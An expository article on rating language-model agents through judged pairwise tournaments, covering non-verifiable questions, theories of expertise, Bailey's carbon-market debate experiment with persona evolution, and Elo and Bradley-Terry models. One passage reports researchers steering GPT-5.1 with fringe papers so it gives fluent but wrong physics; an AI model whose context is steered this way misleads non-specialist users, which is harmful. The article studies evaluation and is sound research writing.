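# Judging whether language-model agents have gained expertise when no answer can be checked: pairwise tournaments, rating models and their limits

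## What would it mean to get better at a question with no right answer?

A judged tournament compares AI systems on questions that have no agreed answer. Two systems answer the same question in writing, and a judge, either a person or another AI system, reads both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. A statistical model then turns many verdicts into a rating for each contestant. The contestants run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to reply to text with text.

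Researchers usually test language models by marking their answers against a key. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that for many complex tasks a definitive answer is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish. Advice on climate policy is one example. In *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, Bailey (2025) used a tournament to test whether AI agents had gained expertise after many rounds of discussing carbon markets with one another. But it is not obvious what gaining expertise means when nobody knows the right answers.

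### Questions that nobody can mark

The classic account of such questions comes from town planning. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) called the problems of social policy "wicked" and contrasted them with the "tame" problems that science had developed to deal with. Finding checkmate in five moves is a tame problem because the rules of chess define a solution and anybody can check one. No such rules exist for deciding where to put a motorway. People disagree about the public good, about what is fair and even about what the problem is, and each description of the problem already favours some remedy. No test can settle the matter afterwards, because the consequences keep spreading for years and nobody can build the road twice to compare.

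Rittel and Webber argued that solutions to wicked problems are better or worse rather than true or false, and that many people have a fair claim to judge them but no one has the authority to settle the argument. It is therefore still possible to get better at solving these problems. A plan for a forest that overlooks the people living in it is worse than one that takes them into account, and a critic can say so without knowing what the right plan would be.

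A question is non-verifiable when there is no agreed procedure for telling a right answer from a wrong one, now or within a useful time. Writing a function that sorts a list of dates, by contrast, is a verifiable task. Whoever sets it can prepare two hundred lists with their correct orderings, run the function on them, and see within seconds whether it passes. The tests may miss a fault, but everyone gets the same result and accepts the procedure.

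One of the nine questions that Bailey gave the agents to discuss was whether carbon offset projects should go ahead quickly and at scale, even if consultation with the people affected is still imperfect. (An offset project, such as protecting a forest, sells credits for the emissions it prevents or absorbs, and buyers count those credits against their own emissions.) To mark an answer, an examiner would need to know how much carbon the quick projects save compared with a world in which they never happened, but nobody can observe that world. The examiner would also need to decide how to weigh tonnes of carbon against a village's right to refuse, and governments, companies and indigenous groups would each weigh them differently.

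Verifiability comes in degrees. Even if an answer on carbon markets can't be verified as a whole, a reader can check whether a treaty it cites exists. A question can also be non-verifiable without being wicked. For example, there is no agreed answer to which of two pieces of handwriting is finer, but no one's livelihood depends on it.

### How an agent changes while its model stays the same

An agent is a language model together with its instructions, memory and tools. Most people who use a model cannot change its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, but they can change nearly everything else about the agent. The model produces its reply from its context, which is all the text it is given, including standing instructions, saved notes, search results and the question. It draws an answer *y* from a probability distribution *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *c*, *x*), where *x* is the question,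 *c* is the rest of the context and θ stands for the weights. Changing *c* while θ and *x* stay fixed changes the likely answers, so two agents that share a model can write quite different things.

Bailey's agents changed through their context, while their weights stayed fixed. Each had a persona, such as a macroeconomist or an indigenous rights advocate, in a file that listed its worldview, priorities and preferred kinds of evidence. The software rebuilt the context from that file before every statement and could add notes from earlier discussions. After each round, the agent wrote a reflection on what had gone well or badly. In some conditions (experimental versions of an agent), it could also rewrite permitted parts of its persona file after enough debates, a step Bailey calls context evolution.

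A new context can just as easily make an agent worse. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ten papers on each of two physics subjects. The papers came from viXra, an online archive of unorthodox work, and the researchers instructed the model to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream physics. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject. The resulting agents wrote fluent, detailed answers in which the physics was mostly wrong. One subject was the fine-structure constant, a number that governs the strength of electromagnetic forces and that no accepted theory explains. The altered agent gave several explanations for it, including one based on the best way to pack spheres. The researchers saw no reason to think that non-specialists would find such answers unconvincing.

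### Three things "expertise" could mean

Getting better could mean knowing more true things. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, the sociologist of science Collins (2016) rejects a view he attributes to many philosophers, that experts hold more true and justified beliefs than other people. He sees expertise as fluency in the ways of a community, so a person can be an expert in astrology just as in astronomy. Still, most people who consult an adviser hope for true statements, and a judge can look for them in a written answer as far as the judge's own knowledge allows.

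Collins and colleagues asked a set of language models to write up a supposed discovery by the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors: a black hole of 1,000 solar masses circling a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Neutron stars don't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and LIGO could not have detected a system that massive. One or two of the models noticed the first problem, and none noticed the second. A judge with the same gaps in knowledge would have found nothing wrong with the drafts.

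A second candidate is giving advice that works. After fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the Cumbrian fells in northern England, the authorities had to decide how to manage the sheep there. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) draws on Brian Wynne's study of the episode. The local farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, and in some respects their expertise exceeded that of the government's scientists, who were reluctant to listen to them. The state of the sheep some months later would have shown whose advice was better. Someone comparing a written page from each side could not have seen that outcome, and might well have preferred the scientists' prose. Outcomes in carbon markets take longer to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the other advice had been followed.

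The remaining possibility is that getting better means giving answers that experts would approve of. The same paper distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough to contribute to a field, for example by building a detector, doing a calculation or running a flock. Interactional expertise is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, go on to propose a "strong interactional hypothesis", which says that someone with only interactional expertise can, in principle, match a contributory expert in any test that involves only language. They call it a bold conjecture and say it is hard to prove or disprove.

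Collins tested this on himself after years among gravitational-wave physicists. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) reports that a physicist put seven technical questions to him and to a real specialist, and nine other physicists received the pairs of answers without names. Seven could not tell who was who, and the other two took Collins for the physicist. Yet Collins says he could not do a calculation in the field or help build the apparatus.

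If the hypothesis is even roughly right, a reader cannot tell from written answers whether a person can do the work or can only talk about it well. A tournament judge can directly observe whether an answer reads like an expert's and whether some of its claims are true, but not whether the advice would work. This fits Bailey's instructions to the judge, which are to decide which response better shows the capabilities of an experienced expert.

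Even that much depends on who is reading. In a later test Collins had several groups answer eight questions and several groups mark the answers on a four-point scale, for a maximum of 32. These are the average totals from two of the marking groups:

| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
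| Other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |

The test was very small, and its designer was one of the contestants. But the physicists' scores separated the specialists and Collins from everyone else by at least six points, while the outsiders rated all the answers as about equally expert.

Applying any of this to language models is a stretch, and Collins would resist it. In Collins's view, people acquire expertise by living among experts, which also gives them a sense of which papers to ignore. Collins and colleagues say language models have had no chance to develop that sense. Even if they are right, the distinction can still serve a narrower purpose, which is to describe what a written test can detect.

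### Why evaluators compare pairs

A judge who can recognise an expert-sounding answer could give it a mark out of ten or compare it with another answer. Pairwise comparison goes back to experimental psychology, where researchers asked people which of two weights felt heavier, a judgment that a balance can check. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) applied the same method to qualities that no instrument measures, such as the excellence of handwriting.

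Thurstone supposed that each specimen produces some reaction in the observer, and that the reaction to the same specimen varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. When two typical values lie close together, the observer will sometimes prefer the weaker specimen. How often this happens shows how close they are. If the variation follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the distance between specimens A and B is

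*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> = *z*<sub>AB</sub> √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r*σ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>)

Here *s* is a specimen's typical value, σ is the spread of reactions to it, *r* is the correlation between the two reactions, and *z*<sub>AB</sub> is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the share of judgments that favour A. In the simplest case, all specimens have the same spread and the reactions are independent, so the square root is a constant and can serve as the unit. If judgments split evenly, A and B have the same value. If 84% favour A, it lies one unit above B, and at about 98% it lies two units above. The calculation doesn't need a correct ranking of the specimens, which makes it attractive for questions whose answers can't be checked. The rating formulas now used for language models use the same idea.

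Chatbot Arena brought pairwise comparison to a wide public. A visitor to the website types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. By January 2024 the site had collected around 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because so many strangers were unlikely to score answers by a consistent standard. By then other researchers were already using GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to approximate human voters. Bailey's main judge was a successor, GPT-4.1.

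Even two specialists can give the same answer different marks. When Collins and colleagues had experts mark answers out of ten, one gave the ordinary GPT-5.1 a 6 for its reply on whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, and the other gave the same reply a 10. Both gave the altered agent's reply a 1, so both would have chosen the ordinary model's reply if asked only which was better. Comparing answers removes the effect of a judge's general severity, because it affects both answers equally.

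Pairwise comparison also discards information, which is a strong argument for using marks instead. On three further questions about the constant, the ordinary model got 7s and 8s and the altered agent got only zeros. The verdict "the first answer is better" leaves out the size of that gap. If two such altered agents had been compared, a judge required to choose would have picked a winner, and the winner's rating would have gone up. Chatbot Arena gives its voters a "both are bad" button for such cases. A rating from comparisons also places an agent only relative to the others in its pool, so if every agent in the pool improves by the same amount, the ratings may not change at all.

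Marking also takes less work. If ten agents answer a question, a marker reads each answer once, whereas comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons. Marks can also come with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, which shows where an answer fell short and lets outsiders object to the criteria. On a wicked problem they will object, because deciding how many points to give fairness relative to speed reopens the original dispute. But a judge who just picks a winner also makes a decision of this kind, without writing it down. The two approaches can easily be combined, as when Bailey gave the judge weighted criteria and then asked for a winner or a tie.

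### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a measurement can fail by lacking reliability or validity. It is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its user means to measure. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight three times in a morning is reliable, but it is not a valid way to tell whether a month of running has improved someone's fitness, because weight and fitness are different things.

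Reliability is much easier to demonstrate than validity, since it takes only a second round of judging, but it is not a substitute for validity. Hevner (1930), in *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods*, applied Thurstone's law to judgments of handwriting and offered the internal consistency of the data as support for the law's validity there. Such consistency supports the claim that the judgments fit a single scale, but it doesn't establish what the scale measures. Observers who cared only about neatness would have produced very consistent data on "excellence", and a judge who always picks the longer of two essays on carbon markets will return the same verdicts every time.

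Whether a rating is valid also depends on what the user means by expertise. The same rating could fairly measure how much specialists would approve of an agent's answers but be a bad guide to whether a government should act on them.

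## How is a judged tournament of agents run, from first prompt to final table?

Bailey's tournament was the second stage of an experiment. In the first stage, the agents discussed carbon markets with one another, and the tournament's results are hard to interpret without knowing what they did then.

### Seven personas and nine topics

Bailey gave the seven agents in the discussions personas that cover a wide range of views. The Carbon Trading Advocate sees markets as the most efficient way to cut emissions. The Macro Economist puts national growth and jobs first, and the Technology Positivist trusts blockchain records and algorithms more than consultation. The Indigenous Rights Advocate starts from sovereignty and from free, prior and informed consent, the principle that a community must agree to a project on its land before work begins. The Environmental Scientist wants ecological evidence,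 not political compromise, to settle what counts as adequate climate action. The Civil Society Advocate cares most about transparency and participation, and the Academic Researcher relies on field studies and the history of earlier policies.

All nine topics concern the tension between governments, which want large offset projects quickly, and the people who live on the land, who want a say and a fair share. The first topic asked whether large state-led projects are inherently incompatible with local engagement, and the seventh asked how such projects could measure fairness without too much bureaucracy. On each topic, every agent made an opening statement, spoke in five rounds and made a closing statement, so each agent went through 45 rounds in all. A single topic took more than an hour, according to the time stamps in one agent's log.

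Bailey calls the software Dialectica. An ordinary program sends out the topic, calls on the agents in turn and passes each statement to all the others. Bailey did not tell the agents what the discussion was for, and left out any instruction to win, persuade or reach agreement so that they would have no reason to learn the rhetoric and bluffing that can impress a judge. One strict rule required them to take every factual claim from the evidence in the prompt, not from what the model had learned in training. In the conditions with web search, an agent could query the search service Perplexity before speaking and use the summary it returned.

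### Notes, reflections and edits to the persona

An agent with memory soon has more notes than its prompt can usefully hold, so the software has to select. It gives each note a score:

score = 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × importance

A small separate model turns the note and the search query into lists of numbers, and the software measures relevance by how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Relevance usually lies between 0 and 1, and the software drops notes below about 0.2. Importance is 1 for a note marked high, 0.6 for medium and 0.3 for low. A high-importance note with a relevance of 0.5 scores 0.70, ahead of a low-importance note with a relevance of 0.9, which scores 0.66.

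In its private reflection after each round, the agent also planned what to do differently. If it had reflected on the same topic before, the model condensed the old and new reflections into one summary of the agent's position and lessons. The software stored these summaries and the transcripts for use in later discussions.

Context evolution goes further and changes the persona itself. Bailey allowed this only once an agent had completed at least three discussions and had summaries on at least two topics. The software then gave the model the current persona, the latest summaries and a list of the parts it could change. The model either proposed new wording or left the persona unchanged. The software wrote the permitted edits into the persona file and recorded the reason for each. The model could rewrite the description, perspective, priorities, debating and communication styles, and preferred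 kinds of evidence, but not the areas of expertise.

The edits accumulated over the rounds. On Qwen3 with web search, the Environmental Scientist started with three priorities: ecological integrity above all, rigorous carbon accounting and measurable environmental outcomes. By the last round it had eight, including "adaptive metrics validation" and "equity integration in institutional design", but none of the original three. The Indigenous Rights Advocate kept its three original priorities and gained fourteen more.

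Bailey ran the whole programme of nine topics ten times, in five conditions on each of two models. One model was Qwen3-30b, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and is small enough to run on a local machine. The other was o4-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. The five conditions were:

- a baseline with no memory, web search or context evolution
- memory only
- memory and web search
- memory and context evolution
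- memory, context evolution and web search

### One comparison, step by step

The software saved copies of the agents before and after each topic, and the tournament used copies that had completed all 45 rounds. Each agent faced only agents with the same persona. A Macro Economist with memory alone might face a Macro Economist with memory and context evolution, but never a Technology Positivist. Otherwise a judge might have preferred an answer because its persona's outlook happened to suit the question.

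The questions came from five domains: climate policy, environmental justice, economic analysis, strategic analysis and the integration of all four. Many went well beyond carbon markets, including how to protect indigenous rights while advancing global environmental goals, and which communication strategies do most to change people's behaviour.

Suppose the question is the one about indigenous rights. Each of the two agents receives it together with its persona and whatever notes the software retrieves from its memory. Each writes 200 to 400 words without searching the web, so that any advantage has to come from what it brought along. The prompt mentions neither an opponent nor a judge, because Bailey did not want agents to play to one. (A baseline agent gets a shorter prompt, with a role name in place of the full persona.)

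GPT-4.1 then sees the question and both answers, in random order and without the agents' names. Bailey asked it to apply four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | What the judge should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge depth and sophistication | 35% | Grasp of how policies interact, trade-offs, unintended consequences |
| Evidence quality and integration | 25% | Relevant sources and examples, causal reasoning, factual accuracy |
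| Strategic thinking and problem-solving | 25% | Main barriers, practical steps, likely counterarguments |
| Stakeholder consideration and equity | 15% | Affected communities, fairness, marginalised voices |

The judge gives a verdict with two or three sentences of reasons. The percentages are meant to guide this overall choice. The judge does not score each criterion separately, so nobody computes a weighted total.

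Bailey held three tournaments. The first compared the five Qwen3 conditions, the second the five o4-mini conditions, and the third three conditions from each model. Bailey reports 1,000 comparisons per tournament in the text but 800 in the caption of the results table. Each rating is for a condition and combines all seven personas.

### The final table

The table shows four numbers for each condition. The Elo rating starts at 1200 for every condition, rises with wins and falls with losses. The next two columns come from the Bradley-Terry-Davidson (BTD) model, which accounts for ties separately. In these tables, the raw ability, *s*, is zero for the strongest condition and negative for the rest. The normalised ability is the same result as a multiple of the pool's average, so anything above 1 is better than average. AlphaRank mass is the share of time an imagined population would spend on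 each agent if it always drifted towards agents that do better against the current one.

| Tournament | Condition | Elo | Normalised BTD ability | *s* | AlphaRank mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3: baseline | 1143 | 0.622 | −1.0485 | 0 |
| 1 | Qwen3: memory | 1136 | 0.612 | −1.0645 | 0 |
| 1 | Qwen3: memory + web | 1110 | 0.561 | −1.1508 | 0 |
| 1 | Qwen3: memory + evolution | 1294 | 1.432 | −0.2137 | 0.5 |
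| 1 | Qwen3: memory + evolution + web | 1316 | 1.773 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | o4-mini: baseline | 1094 | 0.524 | −0.9671 | 0 |
| 2 | o4-mini: memory | 1170 | 0.947 | −0.3746 | 0.25 |
| 2 | o4-mini: memory + web | 1204 | 0.891 | −0.4353 | 0.016 |
| 2 | o4-mini: memory + evolution | 1234 | 1.261 | −0.0883 | 0.263 |
| 2 | o4-mini: memory + evolution + web | 1278 | 1.377 | 0 | 0.471 |
| 3 | Qwen3: baseline | 976 | 0.097 | −3.3744 | 0 |
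| 3 | Qwen3: memory | 1066 | 0.236 | −2.4881 | 0 |
| 3 | Qwen3: memory + evolution + web | 1114 | 0.416 | −1.9214 | 0 |
| 3 | o4-mini: baseline | 1173 | 0.570 | −1.6062 | 0 |
| 3 | o4-mini: memory | 1376 | 1.838 | −0.4361 | 0.5 |
| 3 | o4-mini: memory + evolution + web | 1451 | 2.842 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first tournament, the two conditions with context evolution finished far ahead of the other three. The leader's normalised ability was nearly three times the baseline's, so under the BTD model it should beat the baseline almost three times for every loss. Memory alone did not help the Qwen3 agents, and memory with web search came last.

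The same two conditions come out on top in the second tournament, but the gaps are smaller and memory alone clearly helped. In the middle of the table, Elo ranks memory with web search above memory alone, while the BTD model reverses the order.

Bailey concludes that agents which evolve their context dominate on every ranking method, and that editing the persona is the main cause, since web search without it brought no consistent benefit. Bailey also finds that the improvement doesn't depend on the model. In the pooled tournament, the evolved o4-mini agent has the highest Elo rating and ability, but it shares the AlphaRank mass equally with an o4-mini agent that had memory and never edited its persona, which slightly qualifies the first conclusion.

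According to Bailey, discussion raised Qwen3 to about the level of the o4-mini baseline, but not to that of the o4-mini agents that had also taken part in discussions. In the pooled table, the best Qwen3 agent is rated 1114 and the o4-mini baseline 1173. Bailey describes the relative gains as particularly large for Qwen3, but that is hard to see in the pooled ratings, where the best Qwen3 agent is 138 Elo points above its baseline and the best o4-mini agent is 278 above its own. Comparing the first two tournaments cannot settle this because, as Bailey notes, an Elo rating depends on which other agents are in the pool.

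Bailey checked GPT-4.1's verdicts in two ways. Human judges, who did not know which agent had written which answer, compared a random 20% of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 80% of them. Qwen3-30b judged all the pairs again and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 84%, and the conclusions stayed much the same.

### What the discussion logs add

Ratings can show that one agent's answers won more often than another's, but not how the agent came to write them. So Bailey also read the logs to see whether an agent's private reflections predicted what it said next.

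In the seventh topic, on measuring fairness, for example, the Environmental Scientist, running on Qwen3, opened the first round by recommending a mixture of global standards and local adaptation. In its reflection it wrote that it "may have underplayed the tension between global standards and local sovereignty", and it singled out the Indigenous Rights Advocate's argument. Its next statement called for communities to help design the solutions and made Indigenous knowledge a foundation of the scheme. The first statement had already mentioned Indigenous knowledge, so the change is one of emphasis, but it is in the direction the reflection had set.

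Not every change lasted. On the sixth topic, the same agent wrote that the legal force of the United Nations declaration on indigenous rights had surprised it. In its next statement, it endorsed minimum standards for local engagement and warned of "carbon colonialism". In later rounds, it partly withdrew from this position and again argued for keeping ecological accounting separate from political questions of fairness.

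Bailey also compared statements on the first and last of the nine topics for two of the seven Qwen3 personas, with and without context evolution. On the first topic, the Technology Positivist argued that blockchain and AI would remove the need for hierarchical consultation. On the last, the version with context evolution accepted rapid deployment only alongside pilot projects, adjustable thresholds and fairness measures that communities helped to define. The version with memory alone still recommended technological performance measures over "subjective consultations". Both versions of the Indigenous Rights Advocate treated sovereignty as non-negotiable on the last topic, but only the one with context evolution proposed a measurement system in which communities would define success for themselves.

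Bailey judged the evolved versions more sophisticated, but that judgment is based on a small part of the record, and another reader might prefer the plainer statements. Bailey thinks the logs and ratings together support the idea that discussion can be a form of learning, but expects it to help only with the subject discussed. Bailey also says the numbers of agents, topics and rounds were somewhat arbitrary. Longer discussions might stop helping or make agents worse.

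### Other ways to build the tournament

Bailey's judge combined four criteria into one verdict, whereas Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoScientist*, had each criterion judged separately. Their system proposes research ideas in AI and writes the code to test them. Like Bailey's agents, it improves by keeping notes. After each task, one agent records which directions looked promising and which failed, and the system retrieves those notes when a similar task comes up. For the evaluation, they collected 30 research queries from experienced AI researchers. Gemini-3-flash, a Google model, compared pairs of ideas on novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. The paper reports wins, ties and losses on each criterion, without a rating model.

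They also tested the learning directly, by removing it and setting the reduced system against the full one. These are the results from the full system's side:

| Criterion | Full system won | Tie | Reduced system won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Feasibility | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| Relevance | 37% | 47% | 17% |
| Clarity | 33% | 47% | 20% |

In the judge's view, the notes made the ideas more original and more workable but did much less for relevance and clarity. A single rating would have hidden that difference. Lyu and colleagues could also verify part of the system's work, which nobody can do with carbon markets. The share of its code that ran successfully rose from 34% to 45% once the system could draw on lessons from earlier experiments. Their project uses Elo only inside the system, which holds a small tournament among its candidate ideas to choose the one it will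 develop.

The order in which the judge sees the answers also matters, because some judges tend to favour an answer for its position, which researchers call position bias. Randomising the order, as in Bailey's tournament, stops this bias from consistently favouring one agent, but any single verdict may still be due to position. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, had every pair judged twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. Their agents, which did not learn from experience, differed in how they found and combined "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work. The agents had to deliver finished products such as slide decks, web pages and short videos.

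Li and colleagues also compared every agent with every other on all 30 tasks. With five agents, as in their main tests, this made ten pairs, 300 comparisons and 600 verdicts. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, gave every verdict. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results and rescaled the scores so that the best agent got 100 and the worst 0. The agent without skills came last every time, so it scored 0 even though it won some of its comparisons.

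A second judge is another safeguard. *ArenaRL* (2026) used tournaments to train agents as well as to evaluate them. For a set of travel-planning tasks, two models from different families judged each answer against a baseline. The researchers left out ties, calculated a win rate for each judge and averaged the two. Bailey also used a second model, but only to check the first.

People can do more of the judging when there are few enough answers for them to read or watch. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for systems that make a teaching video for a described learner. The ranked preliminary phase had 77 teams, too many for human judges to watch everything, so an automatic judge marked all the videos and the ten best systems went through. Then 59 paid raters made 246 comparisons, about five for each possible pair, and the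 organisers turned these into Elo ratings. A panel of teachers, school principals and professors ranked the final three. The automatic judge was good at spotting weak systems but gave the strongest ones nearly identical scores, and its ranking of them did not match people's preferences.

None of these designs tests the winning agent on the problem it was judged on, with the people concerned. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) comes closer. In that experiment, a language model with fixed weights wrote itself a playbook of 53 rules for guiding group discussions. In comparisons of single decisions, such as whether to speak up, the playbook beat three expert-written prompts 61.4% of the time. The researchers then used it in 462 live sessions with new participants. The groups did as well at their tasks as before, people felt more comfortable speaking, and there was less friction between them.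 But the researchers found a flaw in their comparisons, which had rewarded the facilitator for holding back at each turn without considering how a long silence feels to participants.

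## How do wins, losses and ties become a rating?

The simplest rating is a count of wins, which works well enough when every agent meets every other equally often. With an uneven schedule it is misleading, because an agent can collect wins by meeting weak opponents. A better rating would give more credit for beating a strong agent, but nobody knows which agents are strong before rating them. Elo handles this by updating its estimates of the agents' strengths after every comparison. The Bradley-Terry model, and Davidson's extension of it for ties, are instead fitted to all the results together to find the set of abilities that best explains them.

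### Elo: a running estimate

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the system for chess. It starts from a prediction. If agents A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score is

*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Two agents with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 rating points raises the leader's expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 200 raises it to 0.76. By convention, the scale is set so that a lead of 400 points is equivalent to odds of ten to one.

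After the comparison, A's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new *R*<sub>A</sub> = old *R*<sub>A</sub> + *K* (*S*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>A</sub>)

Here *S*<sub>A</sub> is A's actual score, and *K* sets how far one result can move a rating. Bailey set *K* to 32, a common value, and started every rating at 1200.

Suppose agent A is rated 1300 and agent B 1200, so A's expected score is 0.64. If the judge prefers A's answer, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 11.5 points. If the judge prefers B's, A loses 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points. If the judge declares a tie, A loses about 4.5 points, because a tie counts as 0.5, which is below A's expected score. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the average rating of the pool stays the same.

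The prediction uses the agents' current ratings, so the final ratings depend on the order of the results. For example, agents A and B could both start at 1200 and each win ten of their twenty comparisons. If A wins the first ten and B the last ten, A rises to about 1310 and then falls to about 1135, while B ends at about 1265. The formula then gives B a 68% chance of winning the next comparison. If B wins the first ten instead, their final ratings are reversed. If they alternate wins, they finish within 17 points of each other.

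This is useful for a chess federation, because players improve and decline, and recent games are better evidence of their present strength. The federation can also reduce *K* as a player gains experience, so that an established rating moves slowly. Bailey's tournament had no reason to favour recent results, because the contestants were saved copies of agents that had finished all their discussions, so a copy's last comparison was no more informative than its first.

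The effect also appears in real data. The blogger bryanyzhu describes a demonstration from Chatbot Arena in which running the same votes through Elo in reverse order changed the ratings substantially. A common remedy is to shuffle the results many times, compute the ratings for each order and average them. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Ranking Unraveled* on 2,858 comparisons among 11 language models. Some models still changed places after 1,000 shuffles, and the ranking also depended on whether *K* was 3 or 5. The best *K* in their tests was well below the usual 32, which they attribute to human preferences measuring ability less directly than game results do. They advise against using Elo to rank language models at all.

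### Bradley-Terry: all the results at once

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It gives each agent a fixed ability *s*, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Equivalently, the odds on A are e<sup>*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub></sup> to one. This is Elo's prediction in different units, with one unit of ability equal to about 174 Elo points. The model also closely resembles Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. It differs from Elo in how the abilities are estimated.

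Suppose A beats B in 15 of 20 comparisons. If the true probability of a win for A is *p*, the likelihood of those results is proportional to *p*<sup>15</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>. If A and B have equal abilities, *p* is 0.5. If A's ability is higher by 1.1, *p* is 0.75 and the results are nearly fourteen times as probable. With a difference of 2, they are less than a third as probable as with a difference of 1.1. The best estimate is the difference that makes the results most probable, which is ln 3, or 1.10.

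For a whole pool, the likelihood multiplies such terms over every pair:

*L* = ∏<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> *p*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>*w*<sub>*ij*</sub></sup> (1 − *p*<sub>*ij*</sub>)<sup>*w*<sub>*ji*</sub></sup>

where *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the number of times agent *i* beat agent *j*. A computer searches for the abilities that make *L* as large as possible. Only the win counts enter the formula, so the order of the results drops out, and the two agents with ten wins each come out equal however their wins were spread.

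At the peak, the slope of the logarithm of *L* is zero in every direction. For agent *i* this gives

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*w*<sub>*ij*</sub> − *n*<sub>*ij*</sub> *p*<sub>*ij*</sub>) = 0

with *n*<sub>*ij*</sub> standing for the number of comparisons between the two. In words, the fitted model predicts exactly as many wins for each agent as it really had. For a single comparison the slope is *S* − *p*, the same quantity that appears in brackets in Elo's update. Elo therefore takes one step up the Bradley-Terry likelihood after each result, and then moves on to the next. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the consequence as both a benefit and a drawback. A running score adapts if the contestants change, but it never settles on the true abilities, even when there are true abilities to settle on.

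Because abilities are fixed, the model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has run. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at odds of 1.5 to 1, then A should beat C at odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time. The model's strongest assumption is that odds multiply in this way. Like Elo, the model therefore rules out a cycle in which C usually beats A.

### The zero and the missing links

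Adding 5 to every ability changes none of the differences between them and none of the predictions, so the data can't determine where the scale starts and the analyst has to choose. Chiang and colleagues set the first model on their list to zero. Bailey set the last agent to zero. In all three tournaments the last agent listed was also the strongest, so every other ability in the results table is negative. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, fitted the model to agents that play the card game Exploding Kittens and set the average to 1200 so that the results look like Elo ratings.

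A missing link between contestants is more serious. If A has met B and C has met D, but neither A nor B has met C or D, the data can't show whether A is better than C. A chain of comparisons must connect every pair of agents. Even that isn't enough if all the wins between two groups went the same way. For example, raising an unbeaten agent's estimated ability always makes its results more likely, so the estimate has no upper limit. Bailey's calculation keeps the estimates finite in such cases by including a very small penalty on large abilities.

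Bailey reports that the comparisons in each tournament were fully connected, which was true only because each condition counted as one contestant. Agents met only others with the same persona, so estimating a separate ability for each persona in each condition would have left seven unconnected groups. Rating the conditions connects the groups, but this assumes that memory or context evolution helps an economist as much as it helps an indigenous rights advocate.

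Because the Bradley-Terry model fits each agent's total number of wins, heavy victories over weak opponents can make up for narrow defeats by others. In an example from Ananda Kumar, two agents each play four matches of many games. The first wins two matches by 70% to 30% and loses two by 45% to 55%. The second wins three by 52% to 48% and loses one by the same margin. The model ranks the first agent higher because it won 57.5% of its games, compared with 51% for the second. Counting opponents beaten would rank the second higher, with three to the first agent's two. The two measures also disagreed in Ananda Kumar's own tournament of 50 agents, where one agent came first by games won and eighth by opponents beaten.

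### Why Chatbot Arena gave up Elo

*Benchmarking LLMs in the Wild with Elo Ratings* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, May 2023) introduced Chatbot Arena with a leaderboard of ordinary Elo ratings. The ratings varied a good deal, and no single value of *K* both kept them steady and let a new model's rating rise quickly. For a while the team averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orders of the votes. In December 2023, when the site had collected more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, Chiang and colleagues replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model.

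The Arena team gave two reasons why the chess method didn't suit them. First, chess players need ratings they can update locally after each game, whereas the team held every vote and could recalculate everything at once. Second, most language models don't change after release. On the Arena data, the two methods gave similar average ratings and almost the same ranking, but the team's chosen method was more stable and estimated uncertainty more accurately.

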